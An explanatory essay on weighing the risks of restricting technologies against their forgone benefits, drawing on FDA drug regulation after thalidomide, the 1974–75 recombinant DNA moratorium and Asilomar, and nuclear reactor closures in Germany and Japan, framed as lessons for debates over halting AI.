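# Weighing the risks of building AI against the cost of forgoing it: lessons from restricted and banned technologies

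## Two errors: forbidding a good technology and permitting a harmful one

Governments sometimes stop or slow a technology because they fear what it will do, as they have with nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and experiments on dangerous viruses. Many researchers, campaigners and politicians, and some heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, now want them to do the same with AI. They fear harms ranging from accidents and misuse to human extinction. Their opponents argue that a halt would delay or prevent cures, discoveries and gains in wealth. Nobody can check either forecast in advance, so whoever decides could forbid a good technology or permit a harmful one.

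A regulator can err by permitting a technology that does more harm than good, or by forbidding one that would have done more good than harm. In drug testing, statisticians call approving a drug that does not work a Type I error and rejecting one that works a Type II error. A regulator can eliminate the first kind of error by rejecting everything, or the second by approving everything, but either policy makes the other error more common. Every restriction therefore has an averted harm, the damage it prevented, and a forgone benefit, the good the technology would have done if unrestricted.

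The public sees the harm from approving a bad drug much more easily than the harm from keeping out a good one. When an approved drug kills people, their families, reporters and lawyers know it. When a regulator keeps out a drug that would have saved a thousand people a year, those people die of their disease, and nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) calls the victims of delay "largely anonymous", and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, puts them in an "invisible graveyard". Both sources are hostile to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the 1970s, made the same complaint. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes him as saying that he could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve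 a drug, while hearings that attacked approvals were too many to count. The imbalance can also run the other way. When a permitted technology pollutes the air, it is hard to tell which deaths it caused but easy to see which workers would lose their jobs under a ban.

How much a restriction can achieve depends on the kind of danger. Steam boilers used to burst often, until better steel, safety valves and inspections made that rare. Their danger was a contingent risk, meaning one that depends on how people design, test and run a technology, so engineers can reduce it. Cigarettes pose an inherent risk because they harm smokers however well the factory makes them. The only way to reduce an inherent risk is to use less of the product, or none. A pause for testing would therefore have helped with boilers but not with cigarettes.

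Restrictions come in several forms. A ban forbids a technology outright, while a moratorium forbids it for a time or until someone meets a condition. A phase-out reduces use on a schedule. A licence permits a technology case by case, as in drug approval, and a speed limit allows work to continue but caps its pace or scale.

### Tools for comparing the errors

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives.

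Estimating the harm a restriction caused or prevented also requires estimating what would have happened under the other choice, including what people would have used instead. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Some people without an approved vaccine turned to remedies outside the FDA's reach, which could be sold without proof of safety or effectiveness. Mulligan argues that a cost-benefit analysis is incomplete if it ignores these substitutes.

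Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with money. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The method suits small risks but is an unreliable guide to catastrophes because, as Gieringer notes, people demand more money to accept a risk as it grows, and past some point no sum is enough.

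Health economists often measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life years rather than money. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5, so ten years at 0.7 come to 7.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. An irreversible dam, for example, might have an even chance of being worth +100 or −100, so building it now has an expected value of zero. If a year's study would determine which, and the delay would reduce the value by 10, waiting is worth 40, because it gives a 50% chance of gaining 100, minus the 10 lost to delay. If the study would provide no new information, waiting only loses the 10. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require restriction before anyone has proved harm.

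### The break-even risk

Suppose a new technology is worth 10 to a society if it works and costs 90 if it ends in disaster, and forgoing it leaves things at zero. Write *p* for the probability of disaster. The expected value of building is

10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p* = 10 − 100*p*,

which is zero when *p* is 0.1. This 10% is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and forgoing have equal expected value. With a benefit *B* and a loss *L*, it is *B* / (*B* + *L*). Raise the loss from 90 to 9,990 and the break-even risk falls from 10% to 0.1%.

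So far we have assumed that forgoing the technology does no harm, which is seldom true. People may keep dying of a disease it would have cured. The deaths and dangers that continue if nobody builds are called the background risk. If this risk makes the status quo worth −10, building is the better choice when 10 − 100*p* exceeds −10, which means when *p* is below 20%. The acceptable risk has doubled because the alternative is worse, although the technology is as dangerous as before.

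### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Economists have argued for half a century about how to measure both errors in drug approval. Under a 1938 US law, a firm had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the agency objected within a set time. Thalidomide was a sedative that European women also took for morning sickness, and some of them bore children without arms or legs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, judged the drug's testing inadequate, and the 1938 law gave her enough power to keep it off the US market.

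Thalidomide still reached American patients. By Seidman's account, 1,200 American physicians received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten women who used it in early pregnancy had deformed babies. The physicians had no legal duty to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962. Firms now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA no longer had a deadline for its decisions and gained control over tests on people. One measure of the burden is the paperwork filed by the drug company Parke-Davis, which ran to 27 pages for a product in 1938, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

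Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* makes the obvious objection that requiring proof of efficacy was the wrong remedy, because thalidomide did what its makers said but was unsafe. The Cato Institute article it discusses, also titled *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, cites two drug researchers who think the new rules would not have stopped thalidomide either. That is only half convincing, because the American babies were harmed by loose experimental use, which the 1962 law did bring under control.

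Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure both the benefits and the costs of the 1962 drug law. Firms introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962. He attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the law.

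Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones had little value. Peltzman reasoned that doctors soon find out when a drug disappoints, so sales of such drugs should fall within a few years, but sales of the pre-1962 drugs mostly held up. He also checked the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, counting as doubtful any drug that might not work or that had a cheaper equal. By that standard, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70 were doubtful. Even on this harsh count, the law saved buyers at most $100–150 million a year in wasted spending, and he thought the true figure was less than half of that. Buyers lost $300–400 million a year in consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs and what they would have paid. Weaker price competition cost another $50 million. The net loss was equivalent to a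 5–10% tax on drugs.

These sums leave out safety, which Peltzman considered in a longer study. According to Gieringer, Peltzman guessed there that delays to especially good drugs cost $200 million, while avoiding accidents saved less than $50 million.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, dispute Peltzman's estimate of what would have happened without the law. His equation covers demand for drugs and very little else, so his estimate of the law's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, and better toxicology made testing more expensive. Thalidomide itself frightened firms and doctors, and Grabowski and his co-authors quote Stanley Lebergott's view that venturesome research would have shrunk "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Gieringer adds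 that the slowdown began months before the law took effect and that other countries had slowdowns too.

Peltzman can partly answer this objection with his British figures. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of ideas would have hit both countries, and Britain had actually sold thalidomide, so fear does not easily explain why American introductions fell further. Even if the law caused only half of the fall, it would still be a net loss, though a smaller one. Peltzman found that it reduced good and bad drugs about equally, so the lost surplus and the avoided waste would both halve.

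Peltzman's use of consumer surplus to measure a drug's worth is more vulnerable. It infers worth from what people buy, and, as Gieringer points out, worthless patent medicines once sold extremely well. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed this point, then demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Britons had and Americans lacked. The test was unfair because Peltzman's estimate included drugs that nobody had ever developed, which he could not have named. He did mention practolol, a British heart drug, but its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later, after it had damaged patients' eyes.

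Seidman records that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972, and that in 1974 the director of its drugs bureau took back earlier denials that American patients were missing out. The law very probably deprived Americans of some useful medicines, but nobody has established how many, or how many lives they would have saved.

### Pricing a wrong approval and a wrong rejection

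Peltzman asked whether a rule did more good than harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked how strict the rule should be, and whether it should be equally strict for every disease. By convention, a drug passes its trial only if a worthless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. The figure is half of 5% because regulators generally use a two-sided test (*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, 2023). Such conventions came to medicine from factory quality control, where a wrong rejection wastes a good part but doesn't kill anyone.

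Montazerhodjat and Lo price both errors in health. For a wrong rejection they use the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

The years with disability carry weights from 0 for full health to 1 for death, roughly the reverse of the scale for quality-adjusted life years. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005 and untreated terminal cancer 0.519. With US data for 2010, the formula gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For a wrong approval, the same formula gives 0.07 per patient, based on national figures for injuries from medical treatment. Missing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one with side effects. For prostate cancer, missing a good drug is less harmful than a wrong approval.

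They then assume that a drug is as likely to work as not, and add up the expected cost for *N* patients and a trial with *n* people in each arm:

½ × (0.07*N* × α + 0.07*n*) + ½ × (*sN* × β + γ*n* × *sN*).

Here *s* is the severity, α the chance that a worthless drug passes and β the chance that a good one fails. The terms with *n* are the harms of the trial itself. Participants may be taking a useless drug, and each extra participant slightly delays a good drug for everybody (γ is 0.00004). The best threshold and trial size are those that together minimize the total.

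| Disease | Severity | Best threshold (α) | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Conventional rule | any | 2.5% | 1,150–1,664 |

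The conventional rule is about right for HIV, too lax for diabetes and more than ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer. In the final version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the optimal false-positive rate at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

Nobody should adopt the 27.9% threshold for pancreatic cancer as it stands, because it depends heavily on the assumption that the drug has a 50% chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo show that a 60% chance would raise the threshold to 51.2%. Putting a 10% chance into their equations lowers it to about 4%, though that is probably too pessimistic for a drug that has already survived earlier trials. They also count the whole burden of the disease as the harm from a wrong rejection, as if the drug would have cured it, even though they size the trial to detect quite a small improvement. If the drug removed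 only a tenth of the burden, the threshold would fall about as far as it does with a 10% chance of working. And they use the same value for harm, 0.07, for every drug, which does not allow for one as harmful as thalidomide. The thresholds are therefore uncertain, but the ranking of the diseases is much more reliable, since changing the odds or the share of the burden equally for all of them does not alter it.

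Regulators have taken up Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with prior information, largely for other reasons. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on that year's FDA draft guidance, stresses smaller and shorter trials and the use of outside data.

The ranking supports a general rule that the worse the untreated condition, the more risk it is rational to accept. Drugs are an easy case for this rule because the patient who takes the risk is also the one who may benefit, and can refuse. The acceptable risk also depends on what other treatments are available. Prostate cancer scores low partly because doctors can already treat it. The first good drug for pancreatic cancer would lower that disease's severity too, so the second would have to meet a stricter test.

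## Recombinant DNA: a short moratorium followed by graded rules

Unlike drug regulators, who have trial results to go on, molecular biologists in 1974 had to decide whether to continue using recombinant DNA, a new technique, when hardly anyone had measured its dangers. They stopped some experiments for seven months, resumed them under strict rules, and loosened those rules over the following years.

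### The technique and the fear

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, often from different species. To make it, biologists cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that sever the molecule at particular sequences. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, and Ronald Davis showed that one such enzyme leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces it has cut will join easily. A biologist can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copy the gene as they multiply, and may make the protein it codes for. Bacteria given the human gene for insulin, for example, might make insulin. John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had copied frog DNA in this way by October 1973 (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

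In 1971, Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard of the plan and telephoned Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so Pollack feared that escaped bacteria could carry a cancer gene from person to person. Several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available information showed no change in their cancer rates, according to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. But nobody had tested the virus's genes inside a gut bacterium. Berg gave up the experiment, and Mertz sterilized the recombinant molecules she had made.

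At a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would slow cancer research. He said that even five or ten deaths might be "a small price for the number of lives that would be saved".

### The Berg letter and Asilomar

By 1974 other laboratories were asking Cohen for plasmids, some of them to do the experiment Berg had dropped (Time's *Doomsday* quotes Berg as "really shocked"). That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked only for careful thought before anyone did the same with ordinary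 animal DNA. They also wanted an international meeting, and a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or abandoned.

The moratorium had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. It lasted until about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. The rules would be strict at first and change as people learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore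 and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should yet do.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
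| Moderate | Animal virus DNA, or random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
| High | New antibiotic resistance in the more virulent human pathogens | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, bacteria tested for inability to spread |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, cultures over 10 litres that make harmful products | Not to be done with existing containment |

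Geneticists at the meeting realized that they could breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and expected these strains to make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". If they were right, much of the danger depended on which bacteria were used, and engineering could reduce it.

### The rules freeze, then loosen

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four grades of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate requirements for weakened organisms. NIH-funded researchers had to follow the guidelines. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily.

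Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. Yet NIH had written no procedure for changing them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years, Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Officials had to prepare an environmental impact statement and hold hearings, while members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research. In May 1977, opponents filed one lawsuit to stop all recombinant DNA research and another to stop an NIH experiment designed to test how dangerous the research was. The second lawsuit failed in March 1978.

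Some cities imposed their own restrictions. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned from a newspaper that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work in the summer of 1976 and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians. The board reported in January 1977 that the research could proceed under somewhat stricter rules than NIH's. The city adopted those rules and banned P4 work.

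The revised national guidelines, which took effect on 2 January 1979, exempted many experiments and included a procedure for further changes. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the changes that followed. In 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and another prominent biologist proposed making the rules voluntary. The NIH committee refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

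### What the delay cost

The evidence of lost work comes from individual cases. Mertz might have been the first to clone a gene, but she left that work to Cohen and Boyer. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the clones. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and Cold Spring Harbor while they waited for their own laboratory. Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared delay under the Cambridge rules and took key cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. In most of these cases the work moved or restarted, so the loss was probably months rather than years.

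Genentech made human insulin, the best-known product of recombinant DNA, before NIH had relaxed any of its rules. Boyer had co-founded the company in April 1976. Cloning the natural human insulin gene would have required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial gene, which was subject to looser rules. Its scientists used this method to make somatostatin, a human hormone, in bacteria by December 1977 and human insulin in September 1978. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982. Diabetics had insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime, so even a delay of a year or two would have done limited harm. The rules may have done more harm to less visible projects, particularly work on animal viruses, where they were strictest.

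Cambridge's rules may even have helped its biotechnology industry. Biogen chose the city in 1980 partly because, as one of its executives wrote, "the battle has been fought" there. Neighbouring Somerville had no rules, and hostile residents drove another company away. Scheffler argues that settled local rules helped make greater Boston the densest biotechnology cluster in the world. The rules were probably a secondary cause, since Biogen's advisers mainly wanted to be near MIT and Harvard.

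### Was the danger ever there?

The experiment that opponents had tried to stop used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH put its DNA into *E. coli* to see whether the bacteria could pass on the infection. They reported in 1979 that mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. Specialists in infection had reviewed what was known about the K-12 strain at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They thought it very unlikely that anyone could turn the strain into an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, that bacteria cannot remove, so a stray piece of animal DNA would seldom produce a working protein in a bacterium.

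All this suggests that the danger from ordinary experiments was tiny from the start. If containment had been what kept people from falling ill, illness should have appeared when NIH relaxed it and thousands more people took up the technique, but none did. Containment also failed at times. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge, which caused a political crisis but no known illness. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated", although they admire the meeting.

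There is much less evidence about the most dangerous experiments, because few people have been free to try them. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 as exempt, except with DNA from dangerous pathogens. But the guide still lists prior NIH approval as a requirement for cloning a very potent toxin or giving a microbe drug resistance that could undermine treatment. Berg and his co-signers had named both kinds of experiment in 1974.

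Some people knew part of this at the time. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infection, who understood how weak the K-12 strain was. Asking them would have taken little effort. But nobody knew about introns until 1977, and nobody had yet fed mice bacteria that carried a virus's genes. It was reasonable to be unsure in 1974, though less reasonable to write the 1976 rules without those experts.

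### Option value in practice

The case for the pause does not depend on the danger having been real. Suppose a pause costs *d*. Without it, the experiments have a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and the pause has a chance *r* of revealing that danger in time. In this very simple version of economists' models of learning by waiting, the pause is worthwhile when

*r* × *p* × *L* > *d*.

If *d* is 1, *L* is 10,000 and *r* is one half, waiting is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.02%. The Berg moratorium had a low *d* because it lasted seven months and left most biological research unrestricted, so even someone who thought disaster very unlikely could have supported it.

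The moratorium's *r* is harder to defend. Its seven months produced a containment scheme and a plan to use weakened bacteria, but hardly any new data on the hazards. The data came later, while researchers worked under the guidelines. Most of the option value therefore came from rules that let research continue and were meant to change with the evidence.

The rules did not change for two and a half years. By the middle of 1977 specialists had good reasons to think the rules for K-12 too strict, but researchers had to keep taking precautions that the evidence no longer supported. Learning has option value only if people can act on what they learn. Factors other than new findings also helped to loosen the rules. The evidence for exempting K-12 was already available by 1981, but the exemption that year came after a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees, and Scheffler links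 the loosening of federal rules in those years to the Reagan administration's general enthusiasm for deregulation.

### Who decided, and what they left out

Berg chose the guests at Asilomar, and nearly all were molecular biologists with a stake in the outcome. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation but had no one at the meeting. Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter.

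The scientists wrote rules that NIH later had to loosen, though people with such interests might be expected to write lax ones. This answers part of the criticism, but critics can reply that strict rules also served the scientists by helping to keep Congress from taking control. From 1978 NIH did widen its committee, adding 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

A more serious problem was the agenda. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological weapons, even though he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organizers left its statement out. An existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force a month later, and in 1982 the NIH committee cited it when declining to add a ban on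 weapons work to the guidelines. That was a weak reason, since the Soviet Union had signed the convention and had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, as Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. A statement from Asilomar would probably not have stopped the programme, but leaving weapons off the agenda meant that the scientists, who examined accidents closely, gave almost no attention to deliberate misuse.

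The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the meeting had given no explicit thought to wider social and ethical implications (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The organizers replied that debating ethics would have crowded out the technical question. They were probably right that 150 people could not have settled both in four days, but that was a reason to hold a second meeting on ethics with different participants.

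At the fiftieth anniversary, people still disagreed about whether Asilomar was a model. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that its real legacy is the habit of scientific self-regulation, which protects scientists' autonomy for a while but breeds distrust in the long run. Imperiale and Casadevall see "a remarkable success story" that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. The organizers of the 2025 meeting at Asilomar accepted some of the criticism. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports more than 300 participants, including regulators, social scientists and artists, and the programme covered biological weapons.

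The moratorium may be harder to repeat than the Asilomar meeting. In 1974, a letter in a journal could reach nearly everyone who knew how to do the experiments. An interviewee in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) doubted that anything like the original Asilomar could happen again, because the tools are now cheap and widely available.

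## Nuclear power: what was lost by closing and not building reactors

Restrictions on nuclear power have lasted for decades, whereas the recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months and stopped only a few kinds of experiment. When governments closed reactors or utilities stopped building them, other power stations, many of them coal-fired, supplied the electricity instead. Economists have tried to estimate how many people the extra smoke killed and to compare that number with the deaths from reactor accidents.

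### What people feared and what they stopped

A nuclear reactor splits atoms of uranium or plutonium to make heat. Its fuel stays hot after shutdown, so if the cooling fails, the core can melt and release radioactive material. A core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, explosions tore a reactor open in April 1986 and the core burned in the open air. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a tsunami knocked out the backup generators in March 2011, and three cores melted. Opponents of nuclear power also feared its long-lived waste and the spread of nuclear weapons.

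Much of the accident risk depended on how reactors were designed and how plants were sited and protected. Chernobyl's reactor had critical design flaws, and engineers later modified the other reactors of its type. Another Japanese plant, Onagawa, was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by waves of similar height. But it stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre sea wall, while Fukushima's wall was 5.7 metres. Onagawa shut down safely and served as a refuge after the tsunami, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024).

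After Three Mile Island, US regulators tightened safety rules and held back licences, but no law banned new reactors. Utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Ukraine's parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new plants in 1990 (The Nation, *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*).

Germany closed working reactors. An earlier government had planned to shut them all by 2022. Angela Merkel's government postponed the date, but reversed that decision days after the Fukushima accident. Germany then had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. It shut eight at once and the last three in April 2023.

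### The three accidents and deaths per unit of electricity

| Accident | Deaths from explosion or radiation so far | Projected cancer deaths | Deaths from evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | None | Too few to detect, if any | None known |
| Chernobyl | About 30 within months, and some later | 4,000 to 93,000 | No reliable count |
| Fukushima Daiichi | None or one | 130 to several hundred | 573 in an early count, 1,232 by March 2015 |

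The accident at Three Mile Island exposed people living nearby, on average, to less radiation than people get from natural sources in two days. The low projection for Chernobyl, up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people, came in 2005 from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and affected governments. Greenpeace projected about 93,000 deaths worldwide. Much of the gap depends on whether tiny doses, spread over hundreds of millions of people, cause cancer in proportion to their size. Counting cases can't settle this, because the extra cancers would be too few to detect among those people get anyway.

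Japan's government has attributed one Fukushima worker's death to radiation. The evacuation killed far more people, many of them old or ill. The Fukushima figures come from *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, which gives the early count, and *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019).

Researchers compare the safety of energy sources by dividing deaths by the electricity produced. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that coal power in Europe kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), nearly all through air pollution, and gas about 3. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 TWh, so the three accidents caused about 0.05 deaths per TWh using the Chernobyl Forum's figure, or about 1 using Greenpeace's. Even with Greenpeace's figure, coal kills about 25 times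 as many people per TWh as nuclear accidents have.

Accidents have nevertheless been more frequent than engineers' calculations suggest. The reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with one major accident per 7,000 reactor-years. The calculated rate of core damage for older American reactors is one per 20,000 reactor-years.

### Germany: coal and imports filled the gap

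*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how German power stations would have operated if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had stayed open. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because renewable capacity doubled, coal became cheaper and many old plants shut during the same years.

They trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 4.5 million observations of hourly output at individual plants. The model predicted each plant's output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and the other plants available. To account for imports, they treated each border connection as a plant. They then ran the model twice, the second time subtracting from demand what the closed reactors would have produced at 80% of capacity. The difference between the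 two runs was their estimate of the phase-out's effect.

Hourly data for individual plants began only in 2015, so the model had to estimate even the plants' actual output for earlier years. On data held back from training, it explained 61% of the hourly variation in how hard plants ran and 93% of the annual variation. The annual figure matters more because the estimate of deaths depends on a plant's total emissions over the year.

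The closures removed 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 TWh, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier coal. Jarvis and his co-authors estimate that the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They value those deaths at $8.7 billion, using $7.9 million per statistical life. Carbon emissions added $1.8 billion, more expensive generation $1.6 billion and illness $0.2 billion. Subtracting $0.2 billion for lower accident risk and less waste, the only benefit they counted, leaves a net cost of about $12.2 billion a year. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that the 1,100 deaths include only residents of Germany, although the pollution crosses borders.

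The version published in a journal in 2022, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, gives a lower cost of €3–8 billion a year. The change of currency explains little of the difference, because $12.2 billion was worth about €10.8 billion in 2017. The most likely explanation is that they counted or valued the deaths differently, since the 2020 total was very sensitive to both. Valuing a life at $3 million, an OECD figure for Germany, reduced that total to $6.4 billion. A second method, based on pollution monitors near power stations, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion, though it counted only people living within 20 km. Either change would bring the total inside the published range.

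In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out, whose victims were as anonymous as those of a delayed drug.

### Japan: expensive electricity in cold weather

Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Utilities imported fossil fuels to replace the lost power, and household electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices generally rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, which allowed Neidell and colleagues to separate the effect of price from other changes after the earthquake.

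A 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3%, and the response was strongest in winter, when most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. In freezing weather, deaths rose more where electricity had become more expensive. Neidell and his co-authors attribute 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities to higher prices between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total was over 4,500. The national figure is rough because the effect appeared only below 0 °C. Sapporo, in the far north, has about 2,000 hours a year that cold, while most of the other cities have fewer than 100. The effect persisted when the researchers excluded the northern regions.

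They compare these deaths with the deaths from the accident, but closing the reactors could prevent only a future accident. Japan's 54 reactors would have run for about 200 reactor-years in that period. At the world's historical accident rate, that means a 3% chance of another major accident. If such an accident had killed as many people as Fukushima, the expected toll would have been about 40 deaths. Japan's risk may well have been above average, given its earthquakes and the weak defences at Fukushima, so it was valuable to pause and inspect the other plants before deciding whether to restart them. But even a risk ten times higher would not justify closing all of them for years, judged by deaths alone.

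### Reactors that nobody built

The loss from reactors that were never built is harder to estimate. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied 34 countries that have had nuclear power. After Chernobyl, the number of operating reactors in the average country grew by 0.301 fewer per year, which over 34 countries and 38 years comes to 389 missing reactors. They used satellite data for 2001–2020 to measure how much air pollution fell in the nearest city when a nuclear plant opened, and from that calculated the gain in life expectancy. Each plant saved about 816,000 life years, so the missing reactors would have saved about 318 million.

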